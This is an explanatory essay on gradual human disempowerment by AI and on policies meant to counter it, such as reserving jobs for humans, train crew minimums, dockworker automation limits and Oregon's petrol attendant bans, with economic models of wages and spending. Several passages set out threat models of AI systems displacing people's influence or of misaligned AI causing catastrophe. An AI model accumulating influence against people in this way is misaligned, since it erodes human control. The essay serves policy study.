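# Policies to preserve human economic and political influence against AI: reserved human services, bans on AI ownership, lobbying limits and pro-human voting

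## Why human influence may depend on being needed

Gradual disempowerment is a possible future in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI systems take over the work and decisions that used to require people. This can happen without anyone seizing power, as companies, public agencies and households each hand more tasks to machines that are cheaper or better, until people can no longer change much. To slow this process, researchers and lawyers have proposed reserving certain jobs or official decisions for humans, barring AI systems from owning property, and limiting the money AI companies spend on politics. Some people also hope that voters will choose candidates committed to human influence. A few rules of this kind are already law in some places, often for reasons that predate AI, while others are only proposals. Whether these policies make sense depends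 on why ordinary people have influence.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the worry its present form. The paper is an argument, not an empirical study, and a machine-learning conference published it later that year as a position paper titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

The argument distinguishes two kinds of influence that people have over institutions. They exert explicit influence on purpose, by voting, striking, suing or boycotting a brand. They have implicit influence, without intending to, because institutions need their labour, taxes, skills or obedience. A government that depends on its citizens for revenue and soldiers has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, regardless of who won the last election. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence may matter more, and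 that people overlook it because nobody has lived in a society without it.

For the economy, they cite consumer spending, which makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work. By their figures, the labour share has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Humans therefore make up most of both sides of the market. For the state, the evidence is historical. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the six authors, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that Prussia began to school its commoners in the 1700s because armies of musketeers had become more effective than knights with poorly armed peasants. The elites disliked the change, but military competition forced it on them. Duvenaud suggests that people who were included because they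 were needed might be excluded again once they no longer are. The example explains schooling better than democracy, though, because Prussia taught its peasants to read long before it gave them any say over who governed.

### A town that its employer no longer needs

Suppose a town of 8,000 people has one large employer, a paper mill with 1,500 workers. Because the mill needs them, it pays wages that families can live on, lends engineers to the technical college and complains to the regional government when the clinic cuts its hours. If the managers set pay too low, the workers can walk out and stop production. The town council depends on local taxes, so it also wants residents who have jobs and intend to stay.

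Now the owners install AI systems and robots that can run the mill with thirty people, and a few years later with none. Unlike in the familiar story of a declining factory town, the mill stays open and its output rises. The residents keep all their formal rights. They can still vote for the council and refuse to work at the mill, but refusing no longer hurts the owners. The owners also have little reason to care about the college or the clinic. The mill now provides most of the council's revenue, so councillors who used to focus on keeping families in the town begin to focus on keeping the mill there instead.

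In the past the workers could have retrained or moved. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may remove that option. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex ones. A technology that can do nearly all cognitive work leaves few complex tasks for people. Duvenaud adds that almost everyone owns the ability to work, and a person who loses every other asset can use it to start again. Once nobody will pay for that ability, someone who loses their savings has no obvious way to recover.

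This can happen without the owners disliking the town, because a mill that keeps its workers has higher costs than a rival that does not. It also faces payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety duties that have few equivalents for software. The expectation of automation speeds up the process. A teenager who believes that the mill will automate does not train as a papermaker, so the mill finds fewer skilled applicants and has another reason to automate.

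The economic and political losses then reinforce each other. The mill can spend part of its larger profit persuading the council and the national government to loosen the remaining rules that protect jobs, and looser rules raise its profit again. Tobacco companies worked to influence both legislation and public attitudes in much this way for decades, without AI.

The obvious remedy is to tax the mill and pay the residents, but the paper argues that this would weaken the residents' influence over the council. They had some economic leverage when they funded the council. Once they live on its payments, the council has leverage over them, and they depend on its continued willingness to pay. Duvenaud expects politics under such a system to become a permanent contest over shares, in which many citizens become something like full-time activists for their own group's income.

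The nearest existing case is the rentier state, whose government lives on oil or similar income and so depends less on taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states as evidence that governments grow more independent of citizens they do not need to tax. Duvenaud himself contrasts Saudi Arabia with Norway, where a strong democratic government shared out the oil wealth. Norway's example weakens the argument somewhat, because it suggests that a state with solid democratic institutions can stop depending on its citizens' taxes and still answer to them. But Norway continued to need Norwegians to teach, nurse and police one another, and no country has stopped needing its people's work as well as their taxes.

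Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a more general objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that scenarios of this type include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out the feedback that would slow the process, above all people who notice what is happening and organise against it. This is a fair criticism of the mill town example, since fifteen hundred dismissed workers with votes and free time would resist. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that the pressures reach the economy, culture and the state together, so that each weakens the means of resisting the others. Their reply shows how resistance could fail, but not that it will. Laws that protect human influence would themselves be a form of the resistance Jedlička has in mind.

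The premise about labour also remains a forecast. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), an economics paper that treats full automation as a serious possibility, still describes AI's economic effects so far as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing.

### The proposed rules, and what it pays to break them

Kulveit and colleagues give only a short passage, section 6.3 of their paper, to measures that would stop AI systems from accumulating too much influence, and they outline these measures without drafting any. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit how far AI may act alone in particular fields, and restrict its ownership of assets or its participation in markets. They could also tax AI-generated revenue progressively and use the money to support people's incomes and subsidise human participation in important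 sectors. The last proposal is to build cultural norms under which people value human agency and disapprove of AI that is too autonomous or unaccountable. Elsewhere in the paper, Kulveit and colleagues say that researchers should monitor lobbying because it turns economic power into political power.

In the mill town, an oversight rule might require a human manager to approve any decision to shut a production line. A subsidy might pay for human apprentices. A norm might simply be a habit customers have of asking whether a supplier employs anyone.

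The authors warn that the measures they list usually sacrifice something of value, since firms would otherwise adopt them without being required to. The more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. The authors expect the rules to serve mostly as stopgaps.

Simple arithmetic shows how quickly this bites. Call it the evasion condition: a firm gains by breaking a rule when

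gain from breaking the rule > chance of being caught × penalty.

Suppose a law requires the mill to keep 200 people in jobs that machines could do, at $50,000 a year each. Complying costs the mill $10 million a year. Suppose also that inspectors have a 20 percent chance of catching a violation in any year, and that the fine is $30 million. The expected fine is 0.2 × $30 million, or $6 million a year. Breaking the law therefore saves the mill an average of $4 million a year, even though the fine is three times the annual cost of complying.

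The government can make evasion unprofitable by raising the fine above $50 million or by catching more than one violation in three. A $60 million fine, for example, brings the expected penalty to $12 million, which is more than the $10 million a year that obedience costs. But if better AI then raises that cost to $15 million a year, evasion becomes profitable again, even though the law has not changed. Unlike with most regulation, the temptation to break rules that hold back AI would grow for as long as AI keeps improving.

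The condition is crude because it assumes managers care only about average profit. A manager who risks prison or the loss of an operating licence will be more careful. The condition also leaves out what may be the most common response, obeying the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose. A manager who signs whatever the software recommends may have broken no law, in which case the chance of being caught is zero and no fine, however large, would be a deterrent.

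People also disagree about when to legislate. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a special form of company for AI agents, argues that the remedies for much of human disempowerment will be political. That is reassuring only while politics still responds to voters, which is in doubt. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to tax AI early, before they lose the incentive to do so. Tom Davidson, who has written about AI-assisted coups, leans the other way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes he calls very rough, he points out that a slow problem gives people time to see it develop and respond with better knowledge and tools than they have today. He also thinks that keeping humans in charge could be a serious mistake if trustworthy AI would decide better. Both points have force, but the first assumes that people will still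 have the leverage to respond once the problem is plain, and the mill workers had less leverage after the robots arrived.

### Power lost by everyone, or by nearly everyone

Davidson's main objection is that although most citizens could lose their influence, their leaders probably would not, provided that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their operators intend. If wages disappear, he argues, income flows to the owners of capital, who are human (whether they would remain so is in dispute). Governments and AI companies are also led by people, who are few enough to coordinate and have strong reasons to keep control. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

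Kulveit replied in the comments that formal power can stop being real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Another commenter answered that English kings were forced into that position rather than drifting into it, since one was executed and another deposed along the way.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, notes in *Extreme power concentration* (2025) that power is still widely spread. Over two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1 percent of world GDP. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes a future in which power is concentrated. America still holds elections, and voters grow richer and back whichever candidate offers the best material benefits, but a handful of oligarchs settle foreign policy and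 investment among themselves.

The two diagnoses have much the same implications for most people. Duvenaud says he would be very frightened of a human dictator who did not need human citizens. He expects that people's ties to the state would slowly weaken first, making some faster seizure of power easier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which tries to define the permanent loss of human agency, concedes that a measure of humanity's overall influence does not show how that influence is distributed among people.

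This difference matters a lot for policy because a rule can keep power with humans and still leave most people without it. Suppose the law forbids AI systems to own the paper mill and requires a human to approve its major decisions. A single family living three hundred miles away could meet both requirements, and the town's 8,000 residents would have no more influence over the mill than if an AI system owned it. A tax that pays for local apprenticeships does less to determine who controls the machines, but it gives more people a role in the mill's work. Someone who fears that all of humanity will lose control has reason to prefer the ownership rule, while someone who shares Davidson's view will first want to know how many people a rule empowers.

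## Services that only humans may provide

A reserved human service is one that, by law, only a human may perform or that must include a set amount of human work. These rules act directly on implicit influence. If a law forbids the paper mill to run without papermakers, the owners still need them, and a walkout still stops production. Such a law also keeps more people involved than an ownership rule that a single family can satisfy.

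Legislators reserved some work for people long before AI, usually citing safety. How well these laws work depends on who has to obey them, what counts as a breach, who is likely to notice one and what the penalty is.

### A licence that software cannot hold

Illinois reserved psychotherapy for humans in August 2025. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. This professional must be an individual with a valid state licence, such as a psychologist, social worker, counsellor or music therapist, so an AI system cannot qualify however well it performs.

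The Act restricts both companies that would sell therapy by software and therapists who use software in their work. A therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Therapists may also use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, provided they take full responsibility for what it produces. Before using AI to help with notes from a recorded session, they must get the client's written consent, and accepting general terms of use does not count.

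The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates suspected violations. After a hearing, it can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act does not specify whether violations are counted by app, client or conversation. Suppose an app earns $2 million a year from 10,000 subscribers in Illinois. If the department treats the whole app as one violation, the maximum fine is 0.5 percent of annual revenue, which the company can treat as a business expense. The maximum rises to $100 million if each subscriber counts as a separate violation.

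Some violations are also easier to detect than others. An official can use a search engine to find advertisements for AI therapy, but the conversations are private, and a client who likes the app has no reason to report it.

A weaker design protects only the job title. Anyone may do the work, but only a qualified human may use the name, so a company breaks the law by calling its software a therapist or a nurse. Regulators and rival professionals can easily spot the breach because it happens in public. But the company can fix it just as easily by renaming its therapist a "wellness companion" and changing nothing else. The Illinois Act goes further than a title law because it restricts the practice as well as the advertising. However, it exempts self-help materials that are open to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy", so the label still matters a great deal for those products.

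Legislators have also tried to protect occupations other than therapy in this way. According to Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025), a handful of states restricted the use of AI to replace humans that year, including Illinois, which protected community college teachers, and Oregon, which protected nurses. Most proposals failed, including bills to protect journalists in New York and schoolteachers in Texas, which had not become law by that October.

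### Rules that count people

Besides licensing who may do a job, governments can require a minimum number of workers to be present. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) requires American railroads to assign at least two crew members to each train unless an exception applies. The rule was still in force in mid-August 2026.

The exceptions take up far more of the text than the rule. They cover certain tourist trains, as well as freight trains that load at a mine at 10 miles an hour or less. Smaller railroads can keep one-person freight services they had run for at least two years before June 2024, and can start new ones by giving notice and meeting safety conditions, unless the trains carry particular hazardous loads. Any other railroad can petition the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) for special approval, but must show that one crew member would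 be at least as safe as two and describe any technology that would do the second person's work.

The rule binds individual supervisors and employees as well as the railroad. If a company writes its own operating rule to meet the federal requirement, anyone who breaks the company's rule also breaks the federal one. Breaches should be fairly easy to detect, since trains run on known tracks and the omitted crew member probably has a union that will complain. Violations carry federal civil penalties. Railroads seem to prefer changing the rule to breaking it. The locomotive engineers' union, the BLET, complains that the industry's trade association has asked the government to repeal the rule. Progressive Railroading's *GOP takes another whack at FRA's train-crew rule* (2025) reported a bill in Congress with the same aim. Other railroads have used the rule's exceptions. In April 2026, the FRA invited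 comments on a request by First Coast Railroad to run trains with one person, according to PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026).

A law requiring a human driver in a delivery truck would set a staffing minimum of one, and police could enforce it by looking through the windscreen. Legislators in California and Colorado passed bills to require human drivers in commercial delivery vehicles, but Bloomberg Government reported in October 2025 that the governors had vetoed them.

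In *A people-first vision for the future of work*, Friedler, Booth and colleagues (March 2026) propose extending staffing minimums to teaching and care. They point out that air traffic control and nuclear plants already have minimum staffing levels, and that many states cap the number of young children per teacher. They suggest that Congress write minimums for some industries into federal labour law and have the Department of Labor enforce them. Teachers and nurses could still use AI on their own terms, for example to take notes.

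### The dockworkers' contract

California's governor also vetoed a bill that would have discouraged the automation of dock work. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts obtained a stronger rule without a statute, through a contract between their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), and USMX, the alliance that represents port employers and shipping lines there. Progressive Railroading's *Longshoremen ratify 6-year contract with USMX* (2025) reported that union members ratified the contract on 25 February 2025 and that it runs until 30 September 2030.

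The contract bans fully automated terminals and fully automated container-handling equipment. It also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off vessels. S&P Global (2023) described the same ban on full automation in the previous agreement. "Fully-automated" means "devoid of human interaction", so having one employee watch thirty machines on a screen would arguably be enough to avoid the ban.

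The staffing clause for yard cranes, which stack containers on land, closes much of this gap. Operators may control new cranes remotely, but each crane needs its own operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. The operator must belong to the union's workforce and control the cargo's vertical and horizontal movement, so an employer cannot have one person run a whole row of cranes or give the job to a lower-paid worker in another country.

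Other new technology is open to negotiation. An employer notifies the union and bargains locally for up to 120 days. If they cannot agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute before it goes to an arbitrator for a binding decision. The union can therefore delay most technology and demand jobs in return, but it cannot block it permanently. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes guaranteed jobs alongside partial automation as the union's main gain on technology.

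Enforcement is much stronger than in Illinois, because the people who would lose their jobs work next to the machines. The union can demand an audit by an outsider whom both sides choose. A terminal that has broken the technology rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund that supplements the wages of the port's dockworkers. If a terminal could save $6 million a year by running its yard cranes without 40 operators who cost $150,000 each, it would gain by breaking the contract even if the union caught it immediately, because the fine would be $3.65 million a year. But if a terminal refuses to acknowledge a violation, the union may also withhold its labour, and an idle port costs far more than the fine.

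West Coast dockworkers made a different bargain. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet 5* (2025), which gives the employers' side, quotes a contract that forbids the union to interfere with labour-saving devices. Fortune (2024) reported that the West Coast union had won large pay rises, while driverless vehicles at California ports had eliminated hundreds of jobs. The difference between the coasts therefore partly reflects what each union chose to bargain for.

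### Seventy years of petrol attendants

Most of these rules are too recent to have much of a record. The bans on self-service petrol in New Jersey and Oregon are a better test because they lasted for decades while almost every other state let drivers fill their own tanks. The bans, introduced in New Jersey in 1949 and Oregon in 1951, required stations to employ someone to pump the petrol they sold.

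Legislators had mixed reasons for banning self-service gas from the beginning. New Jersey's law cites the danger of fire, according to CBS News, but Econlife (2026), an economics blog, argues that the legislature actually wanted to stop one station owner from charging 18.9 cents a gallon for self-service when the usual price was 21.9 cents. Oregon's legislators worried about both fire and attendants' jobs, according to Axios' *Time to pump your own gas, Portland* (2023).

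Bans on self-service petrol kept human attendants at the pump. *Customer-Employee Substitution* (Basker, Foster and Klimek, 2017) used census records of American petrol stations from 1977 to 1992. Self-service pumps made up less than 5 percent of the total where a ban applied, compared with 70 percent elsewhere. Some of the self-service pumps recorded under bans may have been reporting errors or legal exemptions. The bans were simple to enforce because drivers pumping their own petrol are easy to see. Under the *New Jersey Statutes*, the state's labour commissioner can sue offenders in summary proceedings, and the penalties go into a dedicated petrol safety account.

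Basker and colleagues also found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than otherwise similar full-service stations. Customers took over the work, so most stations reduced labour without automating the difficult part of the job. Stations also adopted more self-service pumps where the minimum wage was higher, which fits the expectation that firms replace employees sooner when employees cost more.

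The attendants made gas slightly more expensive for drivers. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the economist Vitor Melo used daily prices from individual stations between 2016 and 2019 to study Oregon's partial repeal of the ban in 2018. He compared rural counties that began to allow self-service at all hours with larger counties that did not. Prices in the rural counties fell by 4.4 cents a gallon relative to the others, which saves about $29 a year for someone who buys 656 gallons, the national average Melo gives. *Self Service Gas and Taxes* (2012), from the Oregon Office of Economic Analysis, compared Oregon with Washington and estimated that the ban cost drivers 3 to 5 cents a gallon.

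Melo expects a larger effect in cities, where wages are higher. His figure may also be low because many of the rural stations had been allowed to offer self-service at night since 2016. Supporters of the bans have often denied that there was any saving. The Baker City Herald's *AAA* (2023) reported that petrol cost $5.03 in Vancouver, Washington, which had self-service, and $4.77 across the river in Portland, Oregon, which had only just allowed it. But taxes and supply costs differ between the two states, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the change over time that Melo measured.

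Oregon loosened its ban on drivers pumping their own fuel in stages. It first allowed self-service at night in counties with fewer than 40,000 people, then at all hours in small eastern counties (Brennan, *HB 2426 A Staff Measure Summary*, 2023). It also suspended the ban during several emergencies. By 2023 station owners were struggling to find attendants, and polls showed that most residents favoured having the choice, according to OPB's *Oregon Legislature passes bill allowing motorists to pump their own gas* (2023). The House approved repeal by 47 votes to 10 and the Senate by 16 to 9, with more than half of the Senate's Democrats against.

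The new law gave customers a right to be served by a human. A station may make up to half its pumps self-service, but in the more populous counties it must keep attendants at the rest and charge the same price at both. Without the equal-price rule, a station might charge more for attended service than most people could afford. The state fire marshal can fine stations that break the rules, and customers notice immediately when an attendant is missing. But this kind of right protects jobs only to the extent that customers choose attended service. If most drivers prefer to serve themselves, a station needs little more than one attendant on duty.

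Nobody seems to know how many jobs the repeal cost. Fuel companies had promised not to lay anyone off because they were short of staff. The grocery workers' union, UFCW Local 555, later said that stations had cut jobs and moved some attendants into their shops, according to Convenience Store News. The Wallowa County Chieftain's *Other Views* notes that the union gave no estimate of the total. The union then tried to restore the ban by popular vote, but the sponsors did not submit enough signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Require Gas Pump Attendants Initiative (2024)*.

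New Jersey kept its ban on self-service fueling, which Econlife described as still in force in April 2026. Legislators introduced a bill to allow self-service in January 2026 (LegiPlex, *Motorist Fueling Choice and Convenience Act*, 2026). Earlier attempts to lift the ban failed, partly because many residents like it. The ban has become a local custom with its own bumper stickers, and a senator who proposed repeal told CBS News that he had received abusive emails about it.

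### How much AI help is too much

Under bans on self-service petrol, anyone could see whether an employee or a customer was pumping the fuel. Human work is harder to separate from AI work in therapy, teaching and clerical jobs, because AI can do a growing share of the work while the same person stays in the job.

Illinois restricts AI in therapy by task. AI may analyse anonymised data to track a client's progress, subject to the therapist's review, but it may not detect emotions or mental states. These tasks can be very similar. A program that finds a decline in a client's questionnaire scores seems to be allowed, but one that detects the same decline from the client's voice is probably illegal.

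The Act also restricts which tasks AI may do, but not how much of the service it may supply. A therapist who sees 25 clients a week could buy software that organises her notes, summarises each client's progress and drafts treatment plans, and then see 50. She would still obey the law, because she would hold every conversation herself and approve every plan. But 50 clients would now need one therapist instead of two, and she would leave much of the thinking between sessions to the software. If she began to approve the drafts without reading them properly, she would break the spirit of the rule, but an inspector would find this difficult to prove.

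Headcounts are easier to check because an auditor can compare the number of yard cranes with the number of operators without judging how much each operator contributes. The dockworkers' contract encourages technology that helps operators stack containers faster, since each crane still needs its own person. But a headcount can preserve a job after most of the work has gone. The train rule lets the second crew member ride anywhere on the train, as long as they can do their assigned duties and talk to the engineer. If technology takes over most of those duties, the railroad will still have to pay a second person but will have less reason to hire for skill or judgement.

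A legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring a set number of people and listing the tasks they must perform. It would have to keep updating the list as AI improved, and employers could argue again for a shorter list at each revision.

### Customers who leave the licensed service

The law can act against a firm that breaks a reservation, but many people will stop using the reserved service and ask a general chatbot instead. Someone who talks through a divorce with a chatbot has hired nobody and may not think of the conversation as therapy. Basker and colleagues found a similar shift at petrol stations, where customers did the work of employees.

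It is unclear how far the Illinois Act applies to such conversations. Its definition of therapy includes services that "improve an individual's mental health", which could include much ordinary comforting. But it defines therapeutic communication as taking place in a clinical or professional setting, and its exemption for self-help materials may cover a product that never claims to treat anyone. A company that sells a general assistant has an interest in keeping the word "therapy" out of its marketing and letting customers discover that use themselves.

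Colorado's House of Representatives passed a broader bill in 2026, HB 26-1263, that would ban chatbots from giving mental or physical health advice, according to Reason's *Brickbat*. Such a ban would apply whether or not the chatbot claims to be a therapist. But it would need a definition of advice, and a broad one could stop a chatbot from telling someone to sleep more or see a doctor. It would also remove a free source of help for people who cannot afford licensed care.

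Enforcement has to target the company that supplies the chatbot, because enforcing the rule against customers is hardly practical. New Jersey could stop drivers from pumping their own gas by regulating a few thousand gas stations, but to stop people from confiding in software, a state would have to monitor private conversations. That would harm people's independence more than the loss of some therapists' jobs would.

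The law firm HeplerBroom reads the Illinois Act as covering any provider that serves the state's residents, wherever it is located. Illinois can put pressure on a company in California because the company has American customers and assets to lose. A small overseas developer with no office or bank account in the United States could ignore a $10,000 penalty. The state might ask app stores and payment companies to cut off such a developer, although the Act gives the department no express power to order this. Doing so would also not stop people from running free software on their own computers.

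Physical work is much harder to move abroad. A train has to run on American track, and a container for Savannah has to pass under a crane in Savannah or go to another port. This suggests that reservations will last longest for work that involves heavy equipment or the customer's body, and will be evaded most in services that consist of words. Unfortunately, AI systems already produce words well. Foreign competition also puts pressure on physical industries, but more slowly, because moving port operations takes longer than switching a subscription.

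### Safety as the stated reason

Few of these laws mention influence. The purpose clause of the Illinois Act refers to protecting people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. The National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) quotes a second aim that the clause omits, "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *2015 Oregon Revised Statutes* (2015) listed seventeen reasons for the ban on self-service petrol. Most concerned fire, fumes, slippery ground and access for disabled drivers, and unemployment was fourteenth. The dockworkers' contract, which a union helped to write, is more explicit and lists the protection of its workforce first among its principles.

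The safety reasons for these rules can be good. The FRA argued that without the train rule, railroads could start one-person operations without assessing the risks or telling the agency, METRO Magazine reported. The BLET points to the 2013 Lac-Mégantic disaster, in which a runaway oil train with a one-person crew destroyed the centre of a town in Quebec. A bad therapist can also do serious damage, and a state has reason to want someone it can hold responsible.

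But a safety rule loses its justification once the machine is safe enough. Under the train rule, a railroad qualifies for an exemption by showing that one person is as safe as two. People can also disagree about what the evidence shows. The FRA had abandoned an earlier proposal for a crew minimum, saying that railroads had a strong safety record without one, according to FreightWaves' *Federal Railroad Administration nixes proposed crew size mandate*. In Oregon, decades of uneventful self-service in other states made the fire risk hard to take seriously. If trials one day show that an AI therapist helps clients as much as a human does, the stated purpose of the Illinois Act will become an argument for changing it.

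Friedler and colleagues argue that some jobs should be done by humans because the work builds relationships and matters to society. This reason would still apply if the technology improved. It is plausible for teachers and nurses, but it is a weak reason to reserve the papermaker's work for humans, because his customers have never met him.

Critics doubt that legislators should protect existing jobs at all. Niloy Ray, a lawyer who advises employers, told Bloomberg Government that bans on automation ignore how often technology has created new work. He gave the example of cars, which ended the horse-drawn carriage trade but created jobs for taxi drivers. The example fits AI less well than earlier machines, because AI can also drive taxis. His objection is stronger when applied to timing, since a rule adopted too early may stop people from moving into better jobs while those jobs still exist.

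Whether a reserved job gives workers influence depends largely on what happens when they refuse to work. In October 2024, East and Gulf Coast dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won higher pay and a commitment to further talks on automation, which led to the 2025 contract. Oregon's petrol attendants had far less power. Their union represented nearly 800 workers at 63 of the state's more than 2,000 fuel stations, according to UFCW Local 555's *UFCW 555 Responds to the Passage of HB 2426*. Seventy years of legal protection had given attendants jobs but little leverage, and drivers were happy to pump their own petrol.

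Using law to keep people necessary also weakens the appeal of implicit influence, which is that it does not depend on who wins elections. If a job exists only because a statute requires it, the legislature can quickly remove the need for the worker, as Oregon's very nearly did. Workers can organise to defend the rule, and customers may grow fond of it, as they did in New Jersey. Reserving jobs for humans therefore works better for strengthening the influence people still have than for replacing what they have lost.

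A law meant to preserve human influence would also need a different test for exemptions. A railroad that wants to run trains with a one-person crew must currently give the FRA sixteen kinds of information, including the steepness of the track, the speed of the trains and five years of accident data. The railroad doesn't have to report how many people would lose their jobs, or whether the remaining workers could still stop the trains.

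## What reserved work costs, and the alternative of taxes and subsidies

A law can reserve a job for humans without ensuring that they earn much from it. Suppose the mill town allows only humans to provide therapy, while machines make most other things so cheaply that an hour with a therapist costs ten times as much relative to those goods as it once did. Therapists' total income then depends on whether residents keep going or decide they can do without.

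### How much spending stays with people

Economists describe this choice with a standard formula. The share of all spending that goes to reserved services, s, is

s = a p^(1−σ) / (a p^(1−σ) + 1 − a).

The initial share, a, is the fraction of their money that people would spend on reserved services if these cost the same as AI-made goods. The relative price, p, is the actual price of reserved services divided by the price of AI-made goods. The last term, σ (sigma), measures how readily buyers switch between the two. If p rises by 1 percent, the amount of reserved services people buy relative to AI-made goods falls by about σ percent.

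When σ is below 1, people cut back on human services by less than the price rises, so they spend a larger share of their money on them. When σ is above 1, they cut back by more, and the share shrinks.

Suppose people start by spending 30 percent of their money on reserved services (a = 0.3), and the relative price of those services, p, rises to 10. If σ is 0.5, then p^(1−σ) is the square root of 10, or about 3.16, and the share of spending on reserved services rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.7), or about 57.5 percent. If σ is 2, then p^(1−σ) is 0.1, and the share falls to 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4 percent. The gap widens as AI improves. At a relative price of 100, the share is 81 percent if σ is 0.5 and 0.4 percent if σ is 2.

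However, higher spending on human services does not necessarily mean more jobs. Suppose a household with a σ of 0.5 spends $1,000 a month, including $300 on human services. If AI-made goods become ten times cheaper and therapists keep their prices the same, the household spends $575 on human services and buys nearly twice as many hours. But if therapists raise their prices tenfold because there are too few of them, $575 buys less than a fifth of the hours that $300 used to buy.

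A ban on AI substitutes works by lowering σ. It removes the closest alternative without changing people's tastes, so a person who wants therapy has to choose between a human therapist and something much worse, such as a self-help book. But σ rises again if customers confide in a general chatbot instead. If this raises σ from 0.5 to 1.5, the share in the example falls from 57.5 percent to 12 percent. More customers will probably do this over time, because every improvement in AI makes the human service look more expensive by comparison.

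A successful reservation is therefore costly. In the 57.5 percent case, workers keep their incomes because households spend more than half their budgets on services that machines could supply for a tenth of the price. Workers pay these prices as customers, but so do pensioners and people without jobs. The formula doesn't show who receives the money. If a company owns the clinic, much of the higher price may go to its shareholders.

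### Wages when no law holds machines back

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which no work is reserved for humans. He assumes that developers achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to turn computing power, or compute, into every kind of useful work. He also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing.

In this economy, a worker is worth the compute an employer saves by hiring him. If the mill can replace an hour of a papermaker's work with $12 of compute, it won't pay him more than $12 an hour. But his wage doesn't fall to zero, because compute is scarce and other employers would hire him to save it. Wages eventually level off, while output keeps growing along with compute, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

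Restrepo roughly estimates how small people's share of income could become. A human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. If replacing a worker takes about as much computation as a brain performs, the work of ten billion people is worth at most 10^28 operations a second. He cites an estimate that the economy's computing capacity could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, in which case people would earn less than a trillionth of a trillionth of all income. But he puts the present capacity of the world's computers at about 10^21, far below that of the world's brains, so such a small share may be a very long way off.

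Workers' share of income can vanish without workers becoming poor. Restrepo shows that total wages in his model never fall below their level before AGI, because workers could otherwise withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they used to. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A real zone without AI would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid AI companies for them, although Restrepo expects AI to make both more plentiful. The result also applies only to workers as a group, so an individual worker, such as a papermaker, could still lose most of his pay.

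People's influence depends more on their share of total wealth than on how much they have. A papermaker who earns twice what his father did can afford a better house, but if the mill's owners have become a million times richer, he has no chance of outspending them on lawyers or political advertising.

Reserving work for people removes the ceiling on wages. If the mill may not use machines, the $12 of compute no longer limits the papermaker's wage, and the papermaker can hold out for $40. How much this helps workers in the long run depends on which work the law reserves. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only if people or machines do more of it, or if it becomes extremely valuable. His examples include growing food, producing energy, delivering goods and policing. He calls work supplementary if the economy can grow without more of it, and suggests hospitality,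 the arts, customer support and judging court cases as examples.

Reserving a bottleneck for humans could keep a lot of income with workers but make growth slower for everyone. Reserving supplementary work would cost the economy much less, but workers' share of income would still shrink as the rest of the economy grew.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking AI's work to remain a human bottleneck even without a law reserving it for people. They argue that the cost of doing work with AI is falling quickly, while the cost of checking that work falls slowly because it takes human time. Income should therefore shift to people who can verify AI's output and accept liability for it. But they doubt this arrangement is stable. Companies can profit by skipping the checks, and those that automate junior jobs stop training the people who would do the checking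 later. Experts also help to replace themselves when they write down what they know for machines to learn from.

### Customers who would rather have a person

Some human work may survive because customers want a person to do it. *What will remain for people to do* describes this preference as one of three limits on automation. The other two are comparative advantage, the principle that it can be efficient to leave people the tasks at which they are least far behind, and the moral character of some tasks. Korinek and Juelfs (2023), in *Non-Existent Future of Work*, call jobs "nostalgic" when people keep them because customers prefer a human, and list these jobs among the objections to the idea that labour will become redundant.

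Economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, makes the fullest case that this preference could support a large part of the economy. As AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people become richer in real terms and spend the extra money on different things. The share of American workers in farming fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to less than 2 percent today because people who could afford enough food spent the rest of their money elsewhere. Imas expects a similar shift towards teaching, care, hospitality, crafts and other work where customers are paying partly for the human.

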